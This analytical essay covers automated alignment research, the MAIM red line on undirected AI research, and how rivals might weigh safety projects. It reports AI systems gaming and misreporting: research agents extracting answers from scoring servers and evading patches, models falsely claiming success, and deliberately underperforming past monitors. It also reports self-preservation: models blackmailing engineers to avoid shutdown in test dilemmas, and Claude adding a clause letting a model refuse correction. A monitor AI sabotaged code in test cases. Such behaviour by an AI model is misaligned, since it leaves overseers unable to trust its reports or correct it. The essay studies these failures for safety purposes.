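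Bowkis and colleagues argue that bootstrapping could fail even if no model ever schemes. Suppose Agent 5 writes ten papers, each of which finds Agent 6 safe. The ten findings would be strong evidence if they were independent, but if they all rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they provide little more evidence than one would. Human scientists share assumptions too, but copies of one model also share weights and training. Training on human approval makes the problem worse, because it removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

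In most sciences, later work exposes such errors, but alignment researchers might discover theirs only after the developer had deployed a misaligned model. That model would by then be helping to assess the next one. The chance of at least one error grows with the length of this chain of assessments. If each assessment has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row are all right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

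The evidence for this worry is suggestive so far. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These tests show that models produce misleading work when a task is too hard for them, but not that the work gets past careful reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, and their prediction is about later models and harder research.

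Carlsmith would keep people in the process for this reason. Using an alignment MVP does not require a "hand-off", after which people play no meaningful part in keeping the research safe or sound. People could let the MVP run and step in only when they saw a problem. That would remove most of the delay, but it would not protect against the errors that Bowkis and colleagues fear most, those that people don't see.

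### Keeping pace with capabilities research

The companies' main reason for automating alignment research despite these risks is speed. Anthropic wrote in August that as AI begins to build itself, automating alignment research becomes more important "to let safety research keep pace". Carlsmith gives the fullest version of the argument. Better AI can speed up capabilities research, which produces better AI, and safety research could benefit from the same loop. If safety research continues to depend on "slow, scarce humans" while capabilities research does not, Carlsmith sees "a recipe for disaster", unless the alignment problem turns out to need little work or developers hold back.

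How urgent this is depends on whether faster AI progress speeds up further progress. Shah and colleagues discuss a standard economic model in which A is the efficiency of AI software and I is research effort. The proportional growth rate of A is θ × A^(−β) × I^λ, where θ is a constant, β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, c, then effort rises with efficiency (I = cA) and the growth rate becomes θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster, and a safety team working at a constant pace falls further behind every month.

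The estimates that Shah and colleagues cite do not settle whether the ratio of λ to β is above 1. For computer chess, the field with the best data, the ratio is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which suggests a slowdown. In several other fields the middle estimate is above 1, but the difference is not statistically significant. The model also ignores the need for experiments, so it probably exaggerates the acceleration. Even without an explosion, a single large jump in the speed of capabilities research could leave safety research badly behind.

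The figures in the table below are illustrations, not forecasts. The table assigns human-paced research a speed of 1 and automated research a speed of 10, the modest multiple that Hendrycks and colleagues use for an intelligence recursion.

| What AI automates | Capabilities speed | Safety speed | Time to make ten ordinary years of capabilities progress | Safety work done in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
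| Neither | 1 | 1 | 10 years | 10 years' worth |
| Capabilities only | 10 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year's worth |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 1 year | 10 years' worth |
| Safety only | 1 | 10 | 10 years | 100 years' worth |

If capabilities research will run at ten times human speed regardless, automating safety research too is clearly better than leaving it to people, because ten times as much safety work gets done before models reach any given level of capability. But automating both only restores the balance that existed when neither was automated, and it leaves people nine fewer years to notice a problem, argue about it or pass a law. The most favourable row is the one in which AI speeds up only safety research.

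The argument therefore assumes that capabilities research will be automated anyway. An effective red line would prevent that, so safety research would not have to keep up with automated capabilities research. Carlsmith acknowledges this assumption. The essay emphasizes automation because Carlsmith doubts that the world will manage a long pause, though Carlsmith still calls restraint "extremely important".

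The companies that make this argument are also helping to make its assumption true. Pachocki says that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that capabilities research has already begun to outpace safety research. Anthropic argues that a pause by a single laboratory would change who is in the lead and accomplish little else. It expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. Both companies are pursuing automated safety research in case restraint fails, and neither presents it as a reason to reject restraint.

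The table leaves out several things, some of which weaken the case for restraint. Safety researchers can't do all their work in advance, because some of it requires models that don't exist yet. Bowkis and colleagues note that researchers can now test their solutions reliably only on models weaker than people, and that the solutions may stop working beyond that level. Pachocki thinks it unlikely that anyone will soon have a satisfactory theory of how models apply their training to new situations, at least without help from more powerful AI. If capabilities research were held at a human pace, much of the hundred years' worth of safety work might go into studying models from which researchers could learn little more. The table also treats safety and capabilities research as separate, although many advances serve both.

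Other omissions make the row in which AI automates both look too good. Work that can be measured by benchmarks is easier to automate, and capabilities research relies on benchmarks more than safety research does. If *Automation collapse* is right, people must also keep doing much of the assurance work. Suppose they do a fifth of all safety work at their old pace while AI does the rest a hundred times faster. Safety research then speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8/100), or about 4.8. If capabilities research speeds up by a factor of 10, that is only about half as much, even though AI has automated most safety research. Carlsmith takes some comfort that work which is hard to judge will slow the automation of capabilities research too, but expects the problem to be worse for alignment.

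Computing power is also in short supply, and limiting one kind of research would free chips for the other. This happened on a small scale at OpenAI in August 2026, when the company restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Within a week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2%, and other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. The chips went to whatever work the new rules still allowed, mostly more training and experiments on other models.

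## What automated alignment researchers have done so far

Anthropic published two studies in 2026 in which Claude agents did alignment research largely by themselves. They proposed ideas, wrote the code, ran the experiments and used the results to decide what to try next. In both studies a computer could score every attempt, which makes research much easier to automate. The agents scored higher than human researchers each time, though neither comparison was on equal terms.

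### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a stronger model with feedback from a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weaker model, the teacher, was an open model with half a billion weights, and the stronger model, the student, had four billion. The student was trained to judge which of two chatbot replies was better, using only the teacher's judgements, some of which were wrong.

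The measure of success was "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the student's accuracy after learning from that teacher, and C is the student's accuracy after learning from correct answers instead. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% with correct answers, the gap is 20 percentage points. A student that reaches 64.6% after learning from the teacher has recovered 4.6 of those points, a PGR of 0.23. One that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

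The accuracies in this example are invented, but the two PGRs are the study's main results. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. After five more days, the agents reached 0.97. Their 800 hours of work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

Many of the agents' methods are easy to explain. One trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them, and achieved a PGR of 0.68. Another, which achieved a PGR of 0.78, estimated how likely the teacher was to be wrong about each example, combined that estimate with the student's predictions before training, and trained the student on the corrected answers. Wen and colleagues checked the methods in far less time than they would have needed to invent them, but they expect later agents to produce ideas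 that are harder to verify.

The comparison with the two human researchers is biased in the agents' favour. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours on the problem, a seventh of the agents' total. They were tuning old methods, while the agents had the researchers' code from the start and were free to invent new methods. The agents could also submit unlimited answers to the server that scored them on the test data. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, this effectively let the agents practise on the final test, so the same method would probably score below 0.97 on fresh data of the same kind.

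Results on other tasks are better evidence. Wen and colleagues applied two methods that the agents had found on the chat data to mathematics and computer code, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. They changed only the settings. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and even the lower score was about double what the human-tuned methods achieved. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code, because it relied heavily on the student's judgments before training, which were much less reliable for code.

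Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method had failed in production. But the full report identifies it as the method with a PGR of 0.78, which was not the best one, so the trial is little evidence about the method that was. Wen and colleagues suspect that asking Sonnet 4 only for a one-letter choice was too crude a way to draw out its own opinions. They also concede that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were found on.

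### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner moved from a stand-in problem to faults in real models. Their study covered ten faults in open models with two to seven billion parameters.

For each fault, four agents surveyed the existing research. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result, so it could not invent a rationale afterwards. Another copy of Claude read the code and blocked any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent trained the faulty model for about half an hour on a single chip, received a score and shared the result with the other four.

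The score on each benchmark was the percentage of the gap between the model's starting result and a perfect one that the method closed. A method that raised a model from 0.40 to 0.85, with 1 as the maximum, would close 0.45 of a 0.60 gap and score 75%. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined their scores with a geometric mean, so an agent could not do well by fixing one and neglecting the rest. For three benchmarks, the geometric mean is the cube root of the product. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gaps would therefore score 43%, rather than the 63% an ordinary average would give, and a method that failed to improve one benchmark would score zero.

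| Fault | What the model does | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
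| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. The filter did not exclude methods that made the model more capable, which matters for any safety exemption. It was also fairly loose, because each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so a model could lose several percentage points and still pass.

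For each of the ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another. The agents' methods reduced the bad behaviour for almost every fault and conversation length. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the originals, the biggest of which had 14 billion weights. In separate week-long runs, teams of twelve agents reduced all ten faults at once in models with 32 billion and 72 billion weights.

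The agents showed more persistence than originality. Of their methods for reducing sycophancy, 98% used the same published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues restricted two runs to ideas that an AI judge considered novel, scores stayed about as high. However, the winning method did much better than before in the Petri audit for power seeking and worse in the audit for sycophancy.

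Twenty-eight human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours. For each of the seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake that idea.

This is weak evidence about who is better at research. The people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents tried about 150 methods per fault and revised them as scores came in. Luck probably also contributed to the highest of 150 noisy scores. The 6.4 hours are for a team of five agents, or 32 agent-hours in total, and exclude the time the agents first spent surveying the research.

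Anthropic's web page makes the difference between the agents and human researchers look larger than it was. For deception, it reports that the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap, against 20% for six human researchers. But the 85% is an average of the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% is an average of all six human proposals. According to the same page, the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

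Chen and colleagues say this was not a direct comparison, but they take it as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. That arrangement makes financial sense, since an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use and the human researchers received $150.

### A model that trains a slightly stronger one

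The last experiment in the August study comes closest to what the companies plan. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten faults at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. That version had been through some initial alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. In about 60 hours Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in a Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, after the full programme, closed 72%.

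Sonnet 5 scored 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and the early Opus 4.8 scored 158. The two models were therefore much closer in capability than a weak supervisor and a far stronger system would be. But the bootstrapping plan relies on a series of small steps, and the experiment is encouraging evidence about one of them.

This result is weaker evidence that Sonnet 5 could replace Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 spent its 60 hours raising its score in this same audit, while the full training programme covers many problems besides the ten faults. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive the further training that a commercial model receives.

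The efficiency claims call for the same caution. The winning solution used about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic's web page describes this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, while the full report compares it with published methods for open models, which used about 300,000 to 1.4 million comparisons between answers. These figures are not directly comparable, because Sonnet 5 had a narrower task and worked with a model that was already partly aligned.

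### Cheating

Agents in both studies tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. In the April study, some found patterns in the data that let them ignore the weak teacher, and some extracted correct answers from the scoring server. Wen and colleagues had not predicted this, and when they patched their system, the agents found new ways around it. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. On mathematics and code, some shortcuts also passed tests on a different set of questions, which researchers normally use to detect shortcuts. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

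The August study had stricter controls. The agents never saw the test questions and could run a method only after the monitor approved its code. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 later read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for the fault it targeted, and Chen and colleagues did not report any of the 39 as a finding.

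The true rate could be higher than 2.4%, because that figure counts only what the monitor caught. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. That may not last, since Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

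An AI monitor can also misbehave. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a report with a co-author from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes test cases in which frontier models sabotaged code and gave false labels when asked to monitor other AI systems. These experimental scenarios do not show how often a monitor would do this in ordinary research, but they suggest that people need to check the monitor as well as the agents.

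### How much people directed

Whether research crosses the proposed red line depends on how much people take part in it. In all three experiments, people chose the problem and how to score the results, and agents did most of the remaining work.

| Experiment | What people decided | What agents decided | Closest test case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong supervision, April | The problem, models, data and score; a broad starting point for each agent | Ideas, experiments, analysis and what to try next | B |
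| Ten faults in open models, August | The faults, benchmarks, rules and training time | What to read, which methods to try and what data to use | B |
| Early Opus 4.8, August | The faults, the audit, the training method and the grounds for rejecting a solution | The training examples | C, with much more human control |

In August an AI monitor approved each experiment, so the daily research could go on without a person approving or watching it. A government might call the work fully autonomous if it looked at who approved the experiments, but it would not if it looked at who chose the goals.

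In the April study, people designed the problem and the score, without which the agents would have had nothing to optimise. They also started each agent with a broad research direction, such as giving some training examples more weight than others. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in Import AI (2026) that proposing these directions was "the only meaningful role a human played", which understates the work of designing the problem and the score. Agents with directions reached a PGR of more than four times the human result. When Wen and colleagues left the directions out, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human result. Agents given more detailed instructions, in the form of a fixed sequence of steps, did worse than those that planned their own work.

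By August, human direction no longer made a measurable difference. Chen and colleagues began 30 runs with an idea from a human researcher and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups performed about equally well. The agents still depended on human research, because every run began with a survey of published methods. In a single trial on sycophancy, removing the survey cut the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. The finding about human direction therefore applies to well-studied faults, for which the literature already contains good ideas.

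### Related experiments

Anthropic ran both studies with its own models, so independent replications would be valuable, and it has released the code. According to Anthropic's list of its alignment research, agents that it tested in July 2025 uncovered hidden goals in other models and built safety evaluations. In March 2026 it introduced A3, an agent that corrects safety failures with minimal human intervention. In April 2026 it reported that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone, which is a concern for anyone planning a large automated laboratory.

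The company also found in March 2025 that models could deliberately underperform on machine-learning research without simple AI monitors noticing. Such behaviour would be hard to tell from an honest mistake. In a LessWrong post, *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, Lundqvist (2026) describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to write training documents that would make a model accept correction even in extreme cases. Claude added a clause that allowed the model to refuse changes it found abhorrent. This mistake spoiled the alignment experiment, and Lundqvist found the cause only by pressing Claude for an explanation. This is one user's anecdote, and Claude may have just copied a familiar phrase.

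Evidence from other organisations is mostly about AI research in general. OpenAI's figures for its research intern do not separate alignment from other work. Rank and colleagues' PostTrainBench measures whether agents can automate post-training. Chen and colleagues cite it as further evidence that research agents tend to cheat.

The experiment that Salvaggio describes is a useful contrast, although it also wasn't specifically about alignment. Its agents had no score to optimise, and they persisted with approaches that had plainly failed. Anthropic's agents could hardly make that mistake, because they received a score after each attempt that showed whether they had made progress. The two sets of results are consistent if the scoring explains much of the success of Anthropic's agents.

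### What the scores show about alignment

A better score shows that a model behaves better on a test, but developers want it to behave well in situations nobody has tested. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that a model's behavior on a test can improve without much change in its behavior elsewhere. They studied fictional dilemmas in which a model might, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

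Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in dilemmas very similar to the test cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Adding ethical reasoning to the examples lowered the rate to about 3%, and using more of these examples lowered it to about 1%. Yet training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment", because it removes the misbehaviour that the test measures but leaves most of the misalignment in place.

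They had more success with examples that looked nothing like the test. In these examples, a user faced the dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. This training matched the best earlier result with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in a broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AI systems, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Improvements from such documents persisted through later training. Most of the evidence comes from older and smaller Claude models, and Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why the methods work.

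An automated researcher optimising only for the blackmail test could have stopped at the first remedy, which reduced the misbehaviour rate to 1% but left the model little safer elsewhere. Chen and colleagues guarded against this by using several benchmarks for each fault and keeping another hidden. They needed to do so because they found that methods developed on a single benchmark did not generalise.

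But the hidden tests were fairly similar to the visible ones the agents had optimised for, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose hidden benchmarks and Petri scenarios that involved the same underlying mechanism. They explain that lying under pressure is different from lying on instruction, and that a remedy for one may not work for the other. The 82% for deception therefore provides good evidence about lying under pressure but little evidence about other kinds of deception. Lindsey wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

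Chen and colleagues argue that their kind of research is comparatively safe to automate because remedies are tested against an objective benchmark rather than judged by a fallible person. This partly addresses Bowkis and colleagues' concern about persuasive but mistaken research. But people still choose the benchmarks, and an AI model grades the answers in some of them and in the Petri audits. If that model shares a blind spot with the agents, a high score could hide the kind of error that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

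Some alignment failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one, so agents have no test to optimise against. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict such failures from the faults of earlier models, and building tools that turn a few examples of a new failure into a test.

Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days, which would remove much of the agents' speed advantage. In the August study, five agents could try about 150 methods in two days because each method took half an hour to train. If each attempt took three days, five agents would complete 50 in a month. Chen and colleagues expect alignment research to continue under these conditions but fear that it will advance more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

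## Whether the plans and the red line contradict each other

The leading AI companies want to hand more and more alignment research to AI systems, while the MAIM proposal would have states sabotage AI research that runs without people. The argument that these positions contradict each other has four premises:

1. The companies' plans end in research that people no longer direct.
2. Alignment research done in this way counts as AI research under the red line's definition.
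3. The most valuable automated safety work comes only after a developer has crossed the line.
4. A rival government would not excuse the work because its purpose is safety.

If the plans end in undirected research and the red line covers it, a company that carried out its plan in full would invite sabotage. Under the other two premises, a company that stopped short of the line would give up the safety work it most wants, and one that crossed it would not be helped by explaining that the work was for safety.

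The argument holds for the last stage of the plans but fails for nearly everything the companies do today. For the stages in between, whether it holds depends on how much safety research people can usefully direct and on which outcome a rival fears more.

### Whether people will stop directing the research

Hendrycks and Khoja write that most frontier AI companies are planning for an intelligence recursion. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones, so a temporary lead might become durable. They also quote Sam Altman on doing a decade's worth of research in a year or a month. Both men expect AI to greatly speed up AI research, but neither predicts in these quotations that people will stop directing that research.

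The premise overstates what the companies say they intend, because their later statements are mixed. Anthropic forecast in June 2026 that each version of Claude could build the next without human involvement, but that forecast is not a decision to do it. OpenAI describes an automated researcher that works under human supervision, and Google DeepMind does not treat automation as a primary aim.

The claim that they contradict each other is more plausible as a prediction. Suppose agents can finish a round of research in one week, but people need three more weeks to understand the results before they approve the next round. Dropping the human review would make the research four times as fast. A company that kept the review would fall behind a competitor that dropped it. It could also shorten the review a little at a time without deciding to abolish it.

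*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the same drift from a rival's point of view. MIRI is a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. Abecassis expects AI's help to researchers to grow smoothly, so a developer could approach full autonomy in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

The pressure to drop human review comes from competition, and a red line that applied to every developer would relieve it. If any company that dropped the review risked sabotage, keeping it would no longer be a disadvantage. Jakub Pachocki wants to find ways for people to remain part of OpenAI's self-improvement loop, and an enforced ban on undirected research would give every company a reason to look for such ways. The red line would then support what the companies say they want, but only if rivals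 could distinguish an engineer who understands the research from one who approves 500 changes in a morning without understanding them.

### Whether alignment research counts as AI research

The definition of an intelligence recursion makes no exception for safety research. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the AI systems in a recursion to research better safeguards, so safety research is part of the activity they want to deter. Automated alignment research meets the definition when a fleet of agents aligns the next frontier model without human direction.

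Some alignment research doesn't conflict with the red line. AI agents can test existing models for dishonesty, build monitors or run experiments on small open models without designing the next generation of AI. Anthropic's agents mostly did this kind of work in their 2026 experiments.

A rival may still care more about what the agents could do than what they are doing now. MIRI points out that an appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* lists fully autonomous AI research as one of its "critical capabilities", along with sophisticated cyberattacks and expert-level virology. A system that can do alignment research on its own can probably do capabilities research too, and OpenAI plans to use one system for both.

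In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who also work at MIRI, use "breakout time" to mean the time a country would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. If the country already has systems that can automate AI research, its breakout time may be very short, even with limited computing power. They suggest that countries might have to delete such systems and return to weaker ones, which they say would be difficult to verify. On this view, a company could confine its automated researchers to harmless work and still alarm a rival, because the company could reassign them overnight.

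That concern leads MIRI to propose a much stricter rule than the MAIM proposal does. MIRI would move the red line back to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres, which rivals can monitor more easily. This would rule out most future automated alignment research, because developers need large data centres to train the models that would do it. MIRI accepts that its rule would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep those benefits, and their later line leaves room for alignment research that people direct.

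### Whether the most valuable safety work lies beyond the line

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes a race to build AI as capable as people, but first sets out the best case for one. Part of that case is that alignment research may depend on progress at the frontier. More powerful systems can do more of the research themselves, and they are also better to study because results from weaker systems may not carry over.

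Another reason is that most of the gain in speed comes from removing the last of the human work, which is also when the developer crosses the red line. If AI works a hundred times as fast as people, research goes 4.8 times as fast when people keep a fifth of the work, about 17 times as fast when they keep a twentieth, and 100 times as fast when they keep none.

But faster research is not always more valuable. Choosing the questions and judging whether the answers are right will probably be the last work that people give up. If people stop doing it, agents may produce many papers that share one mistake, as Bowkis and colleagues fear. Capabilities research would speed up at the same time, so developers would have less time to find the mistake.

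Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing partly because it leaves less time for safety research. They borrow a model from Carlsmith in which a developer has a safety range, the level of capability it can handle safely, and a capability frontier, the level it has reached. The developer is safe as long as the frontier stays within the range. If a race doubles the speed of AI progress, models at each level are in use for half as long before stronger ones replace them, so less safety research gets done at every level.

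A red line that held for several years could allow more safety research in total, because developers could keep using the best permitted models throughout. In a hypothetical case, a fully automated laboratory might produce ten units of safety research a month but have only two months before its models were obsolete, for a total of 20. A laboratory directed by people might produce two units a month for three years, or 72 in all. This assumes that all units are equally useful. If some problems arise only in systems more capable than people, three years of work on weaker systems may not solve them.

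A red line might also make some safety research more useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much of this research helps a developer decide when to stop. Tests for dangerous capabilities and audits for hidden objectives are examples. If competition makes it impossible to stop, a developer gains little from learning that its next model is unsafe.

The premise is therefore convincing for one kind of safety research, the alignment of systems whose work people can no longer judge, and doubtful for the rest. How much safety research is of that kind also affects whether deterrence can work. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, who argue that a state which halts its AI development loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. The threat would then give a state little reason to halt. Hendrycks and Khoja reply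 that the threat applies to especially risky methods, such as a recursion, and encourages developers to choose safer ones. This reply works only if developers can do most of the safety research they need with those safer methods.

### What the MAIM authors say about alignment

Hendrycks and colleagues call controlling a recursion a "wicked" problem, a term from planning for problems that have no agreed definition or final solution and that change as people work on them. They do not expect anyone to solve it like a technical puzzle. Mowshowitz's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* goes through their chart of wicked problems, which lists a "tame" technical subproblem for each. For loss of control, the tame subproblem is getting current AI systems to follow instructions. A company could succeed at that and still lose control once its models began designing successors that nobody had tested.

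They nevertheless accept much of the companies' case, including that AI systems would themselves have to research better safeguards during a recursion. They also do not rule out a recursion forever. If humanity attempts one, they want it to take place in "a controlled environment with extensive preparation and oversight", free of the competitive pressure that leads people to accept high risks. They foresee a slow recursion supervised by several states.

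On this view, the companies are right that AI systems will eventually have to do much of the research that keeps stronger AI systems safe, but it doesn't follow that a company should begin alone while its competitors hurry to do the same. OpenAI also promises supervision, but its own staff would do the supervising, and a rival government has no reason to rely on them. The remaining disagreement is about when a recursion starts, how fast it runs and who oversees it.

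Postponing the recursion helps only if states and researchers use the time. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could slow AI development but not halt it permanently, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers make progress without large, easily attacked data centres. States would have to agree on a supervised recursion before developers could run a hidden one without such data centres.

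They would also need good enough safeguards before the supervised recursion started. If all the important safety research required crossing the red line, those safeguards could not exist in time. The proposal thus relies on people to make substantial progress first, using AI systems they direct. They would not need a complete solution, since a slow recursion would give the AI systems time to improve the safeguards. This resembles the companies' plan to use each model to help align a slightly stronger one, and it carries the same risk that an early mistake passes unnoticed from one generation to the next.

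Mowshowitz finds the paper's measures for controlling a recursion insufficient, and adds that good measures would be a reason to move forward rather than a reason for MAIM. The second point would be right if loss of control were the only danger, but a state that could run a recursion safely could also use it to dominate other states. Those states would have more reason to expect the attempt to succeed.

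### How a rival would weigh a safer project

A rival deciding whether to tolerate a project would weigh both of its fears, a loss of control and a strategic monopoly. Its expected loss can be written as:

Expected loss = a × L + m × M

Here a is the chance that the project loses control, and m is the chance that it succeeds under control. L and M are the rival's losses in those two cases. In the remaining cases, the project achieves nothing and does the rival no harm.

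The numbers here are invented. Let L be 100 and M be 80, so that the rival considers domination somewhat less bad than a loss of control. Without much safety work, a is 0.30 and m is 0.20, and the expected loss is 30 + 16 = 46. Good safety work reduces a to 0.05. The chance that the project fails outright stays the same, so m rises to 0.45, and the expected loss is 5 + 36 = 41.

The safety work has removed five-sixths of the danger of losing control, but the rival's expected loss has fallen by only about a ninth, because the developer now gains a monopoly in the cases where it would have lost control. If safety work moves a probability x from a to m in this way, the rival's expected loss changes by x × (M − L). The rival benefits only if it considers loss of control worse than domination, and it benefits little if it considers the two almost equally bad.

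| The rival's assumptions | Expected loss without safety work | Expected loss with safety work | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 100, M = 80 | 46 | 41 | −5 |
| Domination is as bad as loss of control (M = 100) | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Domination is worse (M = 120) | 54 | 59 | +5 |
| Loss of control is far worse (L = 1,000, M = 80) | 316 | 86 | −230 |
| The project's success would do the rival little harm (L = 100, M = 20) | 34 | 14 | −20 |
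| Safety work also helps the project succeed (L = 100, M = 80, m rises to 0.60) | 46 | 53 | +7 |

A government's view of L could therefore settle the matter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that human extinction may be substantially worse for a state than an adversary gaining a decisive advantage. A government that agreed, and believed extinction was a real possibility, would have strong reason to welcome safety work in a rival's laboratory. A government that thought domination by a rival would end its own rule might not care much about the difference between domination and extinction.

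The last row matters because safety work can make a project more likely to succeed. A developer that trusts its models gives them more responsibility and has less reason to stop. If L is 100 and M is 80, the rival is worse off once m exceeds about 0.51.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point without the arithmetic. They argue that the risks from AI may be anti-correlated, because evidence that AI is unlikely to escape human control could make someone more likely to use it to do catastrophic harm. Of the five catastrophic risks they list, alignment alone removes only a takeover by misaligned AI. Two of the others, misuse by whoever controls the AI and a preventive war, directly concern a rival government. The remaining two are a build-up of disruptions that ends in social collapse and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that behave as intended.

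Whether a rival attacks also depends on the risk of retaliation and the other downsides of attacking. Suppose sabotage would halve the expected loss. With L at 100 and M at 80, sabotage is worth 23 to the rival without the safety work and 20.5 with it, so the safety work changes the decision only if the downsides fall between those figures. If M is only 20, sabotage is worth 17 without the safety work and 7 with it, so the work is much more likely to change the decision.

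A rival that sabotaged an AI project could face severe retaliation. The United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike, Wildeford and Delaney write in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. A rival could therefore leave a safety project alone even if it objected to the project. But fear of retaliation would protect a reckless project just as well, so it doesn't favor safety research.

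### What could make a rival more tolerant

The best reply to the premise is that rivals share an interest in avoiding a loss of control. Hendrycks and Khoja write that even a state's allies would have good reason to be alarmed if it began a recursion, since a loss of control would threaten them too. An ally has less to fear from the project's success, so its M is low and safety work should reassure it a good deal. An adversary also wants to avoid a loss of control, but safety work leaves its fear of the project's success in place.

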